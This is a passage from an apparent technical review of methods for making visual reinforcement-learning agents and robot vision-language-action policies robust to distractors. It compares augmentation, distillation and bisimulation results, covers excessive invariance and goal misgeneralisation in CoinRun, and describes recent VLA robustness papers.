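| SRM | random removal of spatial frequencies | 752 (747–757) | 92 (87–97) |
| SimGRL | shifted overlays | 710 (706–714) | 40 (38–43) |
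| TD-MPC2 | none | 599 (592–606) | 40 (39–41) |
| DreamerV3 | none | 635 (629–641) | 64 (63–66) |
| HRSSM | bisimulation | 663 (658–668) | 45 (44–46) |
| Dr. G | contrastive and inverse dynamics losses on altered images | 624 (617–630) | 54 (52–56) |
| VIGOR | consistency losses on overlaid images | 778 (774–782) | 132 (125–139) |

The intervals reflect differences between runs, so they don't show how the ranking would change with other tasks.

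DrQ-v2, SVEA and SRM are the easiest to compare because they share a code base and settings. Strong image augmentation raised the control-suite average by 100 points in SVEA and 126 in SRM, and at least doubled the average on the robot arm.

The evidence on bisimulation is less clear. HRSSM, which adds it to DreamerV3, scored 28 points higher than DreamerV3 on the control suite but 19 lower on the arm. When Park and colleagues instead added VIGOR's losses to DreamerV3, the averages rose to 768 on the control suite and 98 on the arm, so consistency on altered images helped the same base algorithm far more. But HRSSM also has a much smaller recurrent memory than DreamerV3, with 512 numbers against 8,192. In clean training, the agent also never sees the same robot pose in front of two backgrounds, so bisimulation has no such pairs to map to similar representations. In Freed and colleagues' tests,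 where the agents trained with distractors, HRSSM scored more than twice as high as DreamerV3.

Some of the low scores on the robot arm have little to do with distractors. Park and colleagues counted how many training episodes each method took to reach a quarter of TD-MPC2's final return. Agents that never reached that level were counted as 2,000, the training limit. HRSSM averaged 2,000 and SimGRL 1,985, so these agents had barely learned the tasks. DrQ-v2 and SRM learned at similar speeds (1,335 and 1,240 episodes), and so did TD-MPC2 and VIGOR. In both pairs, the method with strong alterations scored more than twice as high as the other under distraction, and faster learning can't explain that difference.

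The averages also depend on the mix of distractors. Of the seven kinds of change on the control suite, three affect the lighting and only one is a background video. SimGRL ranked fourth on average but did best when video filled the whole background, with a normalised score of about 0.79, compared with about 0.05 for TD-MPC2.

### The method or the alteration?

SODA trains the encoder to produce similar representations of original and altered images. In earlier tests on the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, SVEA averaged 38 to 104 points more than SODA when both used the same alteration. But with a video in the sky, switching from random convolution to overlays added 161 points to SVEA's score and 227 to SODA's, so the choice of alteration mattered more than the choice of method.

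Sun and colleagues also note that the better alteration depends on the test. If a table reports each method's results with the alteration best suited to each test, the scores therefore partly reflect what the method's designers knew about the test.

Park and colleagues argue that consistency, not the choice of alteration, makes VIGOR robust. But their experiments show that VIGOR still needs a strong alteration of some kind. The table gives averages over two tasks from each benchmark.

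| Version | Control suite | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 627 | 79 |
| VIGOR with small shifts only | 690 | 113 |
| VIGOR with overlays only | 399 | 149 |
| Full VIGOR | 823 | 238 |

With only small shifts, VIGOR achieved about a third of its full gain over TD-MPC2 on the control suite and about a fifth on the arm. With overlays on every image and no shifts, it did much worse than TD-MPC2 on the control suite. Its standard deviation there was 412, which implies that many attempts failed almost completely.

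Park and colleagues also replaced VIGOR's encoder loss with a contrastive one, which lowered the scores. This is weak evidence against contrastive losses, because the drop may come from the images being matched rather than the kind of loss. According to their formula, the contrastive version matches two slightly shifted images, while the original matches a shifted image with an overlaid one.

### Do the gains add up?

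VIGOR combines augmentation with two invariance losses. On the two control-suite tasks, adding only the encoder loss raised the score by 108 points over the version with neither loss, and adding only the prediction loss raised it by 144. Adding both raised it by 196, less than the sum of 252. On the arm, the separate gains were 32 and 132, and the joint gain of 159 was close to their sum of 164.

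However, these figures don't separate the effect of the losses from that of the overlays. The version with neither loss averaged 626.5 and 79.2, exactly the same as TD-MPC2 on those tasks, so it is almost certainly TD-MPC2 itself, trained without overlays. If so, each single-loss version adds overlays as well as a loss, and none shows the effect of overlays alone.

Distillation and augmentation seem to depend on each other more than they contribute separate gains. In SECANT, copying an expert without strong augmentation didn't make the student robust, and training the expert with strong augmentation didn't work either, but using strong augmentation while the student copied the expert did. Ko and Ok combined the two in a similar way on Procgen. Both methods copy a frozen policy, so they don't show whether mutual distillation would add anything to augmentation.

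Jesson and Jiang describe their larger encoder and longer stack of frames as largely complementary to other ways of improving generalisation. This is plausible, but they did not combine their changes with methods such as phasic policy gradient.

### Why rankings from separate papers mislead

Researchers have tested distillation mainly on Procgen, augmentation mainly under test-time changes to simulated robots, and behavioural metrics mainly with distractors present during training. HRSSM led DreamerV3 by 322 points in Freed and colleagues' tests and by 28 in Park and colleagues' control-suite tests. The tasks and training lengths differed too, but bisimulation looks much stronger in the first result than in the second.

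Results on Procgen aren't directly comparable either. Xie and colleagues trained agents on 500 hard levels for 50 million steps, with three runs per method. Raileanu and colleagues, who tested DrAC, used 200 easy levels and ten runs. Jesson and Jiang also used 200 easy levels, with 25 million steps and five runs.

The choice of network can matter as much to generalisation as the training method. Jesson and Jiang changed the network, without augmentation or distillation, and raised the average normalised score on unseen levels from 0.42 to 0.64, a gain of 52 per cent. The version of DrAC that selects its augmentations automatically improved on PPO by 40 per cent. These percentages come from different scales and base algorithms, so they don't show which method is better. But a difference of this size between two papers could come entirely from the encoder. It could also come from how the encoder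 and algorithm work together, since a similar change to the network didn't help PPO.

Jesson and Jiang write that their agent matches or exceeds the best earlier results on Procgen. They lacked the computing power to run most of the competing methods, so they relied on published scores for the comparison. They also point out that some earlier researchers tuned their settings for each game, while their own agent used one set for all games.

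Direct measurements of invariance are no easier to compare. In the game Chaser, mutual distillation lowered the KL divergence between the policy's actions on original and recoloured images by two thirds. When Raileanu and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, DrAC's Jensen–Shannon divergence was about a third lower than PPO's. These results don't show that mutual distillation is twice as effective, because the studies used different divergence measures and altered the images differently.

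Suppose a policy has two actions and a new background swaps their probabilities. If these are 0.999999 and 0.000001, the KL divergence is 13.8. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 4.5. The agent almost always takes the wrong action in both cases, but the KL divergence is two thirds lower in the second, a drop similar to the one in Chaser. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is only 8 per cent lower, at 0.637 compared with 0.693.

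### Mutual distillation against augmentation

Xie and colleagues compared mutual distillation with PPO, with a PPO agent given twice the size and experience, and with Simple Policy Optimization. They used random convolutions to test robustness but did not include an agent trained on them, although that training method dates from 2019.

Without this comparison, it is unclear how much robustness the second agent adds over a much simpler change. Weltevrede and colleagues' results with ensembles can't answer this, because their student policies copy a fixed teacher and their tests contain no visual distractors.

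Four groups of agents would be enough to compare the approaches: ordinary PPO, PPO with augmentation, mutual distillation, and mutual distillation with augmentation. The augmented agents should use DrAC's separate penalties, which keep altered images out of PPO's probability ratio. All four groups would need the same encoder, levels and total number of steps, counting the steps of both agents in each distillation pair. Three runs per group would probably be too few because Procgen scores vary so much.

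Random convolutions can't be the only test, because they would favour the augmented agents, which have trained on images of that kind. Replacing the background with one from another game would be fairer, as neither approach prepares an agent for it specifically. The researchers should also record returns on the altered images.

The fourth group would show whether the gains are additive. If the pair with augmentation did no better than a single augmented agent, the peer would be redundant once a designer knew which alterations to use. The peer might still be valuable where nobody knows this in advance. Xie and colleagues stress this advantage, objecting that augmentation requires human experts to design the alterations for each task.

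### What each approach requires

The approaches differ in cost as well as in the knowledge they rely on.

| Approach | Knowledge or data | Extra computing | Extra steps in the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a frozen teacher | a teacher that acts well on varied images | one or more students; about 10 minutes each in Four Rooms, after 2 hours for the teacher | none with recorded play; about 12% with random detours |
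| Mutual distillation | varied levels; peers that learn different false cues | a second network throughout training | the second agent's play, 50 million steps in Procgen |
| Augmentation | alterations that don't change the best action; photographs for overlays | altering and processing more images | none by design, but learning may slow down |
| Augmentation with consistency losses | the same as for augmentation | more images and additional losses | few in VIGOR's case |
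| Behavioural metrics | informative rewards; distractors that vary in training | distances between pairs of images, usually with a dynamics model | none by design, but learning may slow down |

Mutual distillation requires no list of harmless alterations, but it still depends on prior knowledge, because whoever wrote Procgen's level generator decided what would change between levels. A robot trained in a single laboratory would lack that variety, and overlaying photographs on its camera images would be much easier than adding hundreds of new rooms.

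Collecting a second agent's experience takes little extra time in a fast simulator, but it doubles the hours of operation on a real robot. Either agent can act alone after training, whereas an ensemble of students has to run all its members every time it acts.

Augmentation doesn't always slow learning. In Park and colleagues' control-suite tests, SVEA needed 605 episodes to reach half of TD-MPC2's final return, while DrQ-v2, which only shifts images slightly, needed 883. On the robot arm, SVEA was slower, needing 1,700 episodes to DrQ-v2's 1,360. SRM was faster than DrQ-v2 on both benchmarks, though only slightly on the arm.

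VIGOR learned about as much per episode as TD-MPC2, but each episode took longer to process. On the same graphics card, TD-MPC2's normalised score was 0.37 higher after three to four hours, 0.06 higher after 14 hours and 0.12 higher after 24 hours. The gap therefore narrowed and then widened, although Park and colleagues call the overhead modest and say that it shrinks as training continues. They attribute the delay mainly to loading and blending photographs. The encoder loss probably adds to the delay, because it compares two encodings of the same frame.

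## Can a policy learn to ignore too much?

Training with recoloured images, masks or invariance losses makes a policy react to less of what its camera records. If the ignored detail affects which action is best, the policy becomes steadier but performs worse. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described this problem in image classifiers, which overreact to some irrelevant changes but miss many changes that alter the correct answer. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to withstand small disturbances were more prone than ordinary ones to miss changes that alter the correct answer.

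### When colour is part of the task

Suppose a robot has to pick up the red ball from a pair, one red and one blue, that are otherwise identical. The red ball is on the left in state 1, and the balls swap places in state 2, so the best action changes from "left" to "right". Now suppose an augmentation $f$ turns every image grey and both balls come out equally bright. The two states then produce the same image. A policy that picks the left ball with probability $p$ on that image succeeds with probability $p$ in state 1 and $1-p$ in state 2. If the states are equally common, it succeeds half the time, whatever $p$ is.

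An invariance penalty carries this failure over to the original colour images. Call them $o_1$ and $o_2$, and suppose training holds the policy's response to each within a total variation of $\xi$ of its response to the grey image. The average success rate on the colour images is then

$$\tfrac12\big[\pi(\text{left} \mid o_1) + \pi(\text{right} \mid o_2)\big] \le \tfrac12 + \xi .$$

With $\xi = 0.05$, the robot succeeds at most 55 per cent of the time, even though the colour images contain all the information it needs. The same augmentation would do no harm if the task were to pick up both balls in any order.

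### Augmentations that remove the answer

On Procgen, Ko and Ok tested an extreme augmentation that replaces every image with a black one, so that all states look alike. Using these images in DrAC's consistency penalties lowered the return on the training levels from 9.2 to 7.35 in Heist and from 5.63 to 1.49 in Chaser.

Applying the black images only after training did much less damage (8.6 and 5.1), probably because the network could then keep its responses to the original images and give an average response to a black screen. Another safeguard was to choose between black images, random colours, cropping and no augmentation during training, based on recent returns (8.84 and 6.74). But this protects the agent only if the harm lowers the training return.

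A policy can learn to ignore colour without scoring worse on ordinary tests. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model for controlling robots, on demonstrations with and without augmentation (strong random changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness). On one set of simulated tasks, the augmented version succeeded in 89.8 per cent of attempts and the plain version in 89.4 per cent. Turning the test images grey cut the plain version's success to 10.0 per cent but left the augmented version's at 90.5 per cent. The augmented version had stopped using colour, and its ordinary score did not show this because the tasks rarely depend on colour.

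The loss appeared when a real robot arm was instructed to pick up a specific ball, either red or blue. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages for 80 attempts.

| Changes during training | Right ball | Wrong ball | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| Hue and the other properties | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| The other properties, hue fixed | 76 | 0 | 4 |

With random hues, the policy grasped a ball almost every time but chose between the balls no better than chance. Shifting all hues by the same angle preserves the difference between the balls' hues, so the two arrangements are not quite identical, but the network apparently didn't learn to use that difference. The failure closely matches the worked example, although these results are success rates after learning from demonstrations rather than returns from reinforcement learning.

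The score of a second model, π0.5, fell less, from 47.5 to 40.0 per cent, which is within the margin of error. It had little room to fall because, even without augmentation, the model picked up the wrong ball almost as often as the right one.

Keeping hue fixed worked for SmolVLA because the remaining changes still imitate differences in lighting. Under a coloured spotlight, the fixed-hue version succeeded in 88.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 21.3 per cent for the plain version. *ReShoot* (2026) instead changes the instruction together with the image. It re-renders a recorded demonstration, replacing the original cube with a blue one, and adds an instruction that names the new colour, so the recorded movement is still correct.

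Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, recolour only chosen objects in the image. In one of their simulated tasks, a green stove light means the robot should take the pot off the stove, and a red light means it should put butter in the pot. Their policy succeeded in 88 per cent of attempts with the green light and 71 per cent with the red. A policy trained with recolouring of the whole image succeeded in 25 and 19 per cent. A policy that ignored the light but otherwise worked could have succeeded about half the time, so ignoring the light can't fully explain these low rates. The two policies also had different encoders.

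Masks can also remove too much. Qi and Yang tested a policy that received only the three-dimensional points belonging to the robot and the objects named in the task. It put a can in its place in 84 per cent of attempts when the path was clear but only 7 per cent when an obstacle blocked it, because the mask had removed the obstacle from the policy's input. Their method uses the mask to mark the important objects but keeps the rest of the scene, and it succeeded in 86 per cent of attempts without the obstacle and 83 per cent with it.

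### The coin at the end of the level

Reward alone can also produce a policy that ignores too much. In CoinRun, the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin, which normally lies at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in the new setting but acts as if it had a different goal.

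An agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident, so the share of coins collected has to be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected 59.13 per cent of the moved coins, against 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, and suggests that better dodging could account for the difference. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with a policy that could not see the coin. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than that policy did, so they may not have ignored it completely.

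In the training levels, the best action is to keep going right, and erasing the coin from the image would not change that. The coin is therefore a visual distractor in those levels by the usual definition, and a policy that ignores it is properly invariant. The coin becomes relevant only when it can appear somewhere other than its training position.

The critic had learned to ignore the coin too. Langosco and colleagues compared its value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin, and found that the coin had no discernible effect. The estimates were highest near the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to go right, and the critic to value the wall.

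Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin at varying positions within only the last fifth of the level also coped with coins anywhere else. The 100,000 levels in the other experiment varied far more overall, but the coin was always at the end.

How much separation an agent needs depends on the game. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes with a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese could appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agents kept using the corner as a cue until that region was quite large.

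### Two features that always coincide

In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then tested them in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. The agents went to the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to it.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the programmer intended. Let $R_{\text{line}}$ be a reward for reaching the line and $R_{\text{yellow}}$ a reward for reaching the yellow object. In every training maze, $R_{\text{line}} = R_{\text{yellow}}$ at every step, so training on either reward with the same random seed would produce the same weights. In the test mazes, the two rewards require opposite choices. An agent that goes to the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time is right 89 per cent of the time under $R_{\text{yellow}}$ and 11 per cent under $R_{\text{line}}$.

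Longer training on the same mazes can't determine which feature the policy follows, because either one earns the same reward. Something else has to favour one feature, such as the network's design, the learning algorithm or information from the programmer. The programmer could provide that information by recolouring the training images, which would mark colour as irrelevant. This would be correct only if the intended goal was the line rather than yellow things.

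The same limit applies to invariance that emerges without an explicit objective. Mutual distillation, for instance, can't separate two features that coincide in both agents' levels, because both agents can learn to use either one and still match each other's outputs. A claim that agents have learned to ignore irrelevant features therefore needs evidence that the training data separated those features from the relevant ones, or a reason to expect the network to use the relevant ones anyway.

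An evaluation of invariance also needs a test in which the policy should change its action. If researchers only recolour the images and measure how little the policy's actions change, a policy that ignores colour entirely gets a perfect score. Xie and colleagues measured a drop in KL divergence on recoloured frames, but that drop can't distinguish such a policy from one that has learned useful invariance.

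### Training a policy both to ignore and to react

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, a paper from May 2026, train a policy on both kinds of change. Their method, PAIR-VLA, fine-tunes a vision-language-action model with PPO in a simulator, where a robot arm has to put a named object on a plate while another object lies on the table as a distractor. For each image $o$, the method creates two more views:

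- The task-preserving view keeps the pixels that show the robot, the target object and the plate, and fills in the rest from a picture of an empty table. With a mask $m$ that is 1 on the pixels to keep and 0 elsewhere, $\tilde o^{\text{prev}} = m \odot o + (1-m) \odot o^{\text{bg}}$. The distractor disappears and the table may look different, but the correct movement is the same.
- The task-altering view shifts and turns the target object and renders the scene again, so the robot may need a different movement.

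Each view has its own loss. With $l$ for the instruction and a bar over $\pi$ to mean that no gradient flows through that term,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o, l)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde o^{\text{prev}}, l)\big)\big],$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sens}} = -\,\mathbb E\big[\min\big(c,\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o, l)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde o^{\text{alt}}, l)\big)\big)\big],$$

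and the total is $\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}} + \alpha \mathcal L_{\text{inv}} + \beta \mathcal L_{\text{sens}}$.

The invariance loss pulls the response to the cluttered image towards the response to the clean one. This direction makes sense because both models were first trained on demonstrations without distractors. The loss closely resembles DrAC's penalty on the policy. Peng and colleagues' results show that such a penalty can work for vision-language-action models, although training the actor directly on altered images failed in Grooten and Vanschoren's tests.

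The sensitivity loss falls as the two responses move apart, until their divergence reaches the cap $c$. Without the cap, the policy could keep lowering the loss by making its actions more extreme. Any difference lowers the loss, even a wrong one. If the object moves left and the arm reaches further right, the loss falls just as it would for the correct movement, and only the task reward in PPO distinguishes the two.

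Peng and colleagues applied the method to OpenVLA and π0.5 and tested both under conditions absent from training. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs of 128 attempts each. "Clutter" is the average over scenes with two, four, six and eight distractors.

| Model and training | Table texture | Lighting | Target pose | Clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, PPO | 87.0 | 72.1 | 83.6 | 68.9 | 77.9 |
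| OpenVLA, both losses | 94.5 | 80.5 | 90.6 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| π0.5, PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| π0.5, invariance loss only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| π0.5, sensitivity loss only | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| π0.5, both losses | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

Using both losses together improved every score, including those under new lighting, even though neither view simulates lighting changes. OpenVLA also learned faster, reaching 90 per cent success with one familiar distractor in 80 training steps, compared with about 240 with PPO alone.

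Most of the gain comes from the invariance loss. The sensitivity loss alone lowered success with new target poses from 56.5 to 53.3 per cent, even though pose is what its training view changes. Peng and colleagues call its gain consistent, which is true of the average score but not of the pose score. Adding the sensitivity loss to the invariance loss raised the texture and lighting scores by about 7 points each, but the pose score by only 1.5. With 384 attempts per score, differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. But if the sensitivity loss works by making the policy respond to the target's position, it is odd that it helps more with texture and lighting than with pose.

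In a separate test, Peng and colleagues built the task-preserving view by moving the camera. The training images covered camera rotations of up to 20 degrees, and within that range π0.5 did equally well with and without the two losses. At 28 degrees, it succeeded in 32.9 per cent of attempts with the losses and 20.6 per cent without them.

The method depends on a person to specify what matters. The simulator supplies exact masks for the robot, the target and the plate, and everything else counts as background. If there were an obstacle on the table, the task-preserving view would delete it, and the invariance loss would train the arm to move as if it weren't there. The task-altering view changes only the target's pose, so nothing in the training stops the policy from learning to ignore colour. All the experiments used one simulated task.

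### Distractors and large robot policies

Pretraining on large collections of images and robot recordings hasn't made these models immune to distractors. In Peng and colleagues' tests with eight distractors on the table, π0.5 succeeded in 21 per cent of attempts after ordinary fine-tuning and 33 per cent after fine-tuning with their method. OpenVLA succeeded in 56 and 72 per cent. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StableVLA*, also found that recent models performed significantly worse under visual disturbances that their training data lacked. They added a small module that filters the visual input, and their model with 0.5 billion parameters was about as robust as models with 7 billion, so size doesn't seem to be the main remedy.

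*TAG* (2026) reports that distracted models mostly grasp just beside the target or take another object, and seldom attempt a movement that the arm can't make. A policy can make these errors because it reacts too much to clutter or because it has lost the detail that identifies the target. Changing the distractors can help show which is the cause. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) tests the model π0 with unrelated objects, with objects similar to the target, and with objects of the same kind and shape that differ only in physical properties. A policy can safely ignore everything about an unrelated object, but to reject one that differs from the target only in physical properties, it must notice the physical difference.

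Some pretrained features are robust to new clutter. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers added random objects to a scene that had not contained them during training. Heat maps of where features from MetaCLIP2, a pretrained vision-language network, respond still highlighted the object the robot was supposed to handle. However, random objects are the easier case, and the heat maps don't show whether the robot's movements stay the same.

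Distractors can also do harm before a robot policy is trained. Many pretraining pipelines use latent action models, which watch videos without recorded actions and infer what action took place between frames. In *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026) report that these models often encode noise when something irrelevant moves in step with the action, because the video alone doesn't show which movement matters. They asked a vision-language model to ignore the distractors and used its representations as training targets, which raised success on simulated robot tasks up to sixfold. The benefit varied widely between vision-language models, and some newer ones did worse than older ones.
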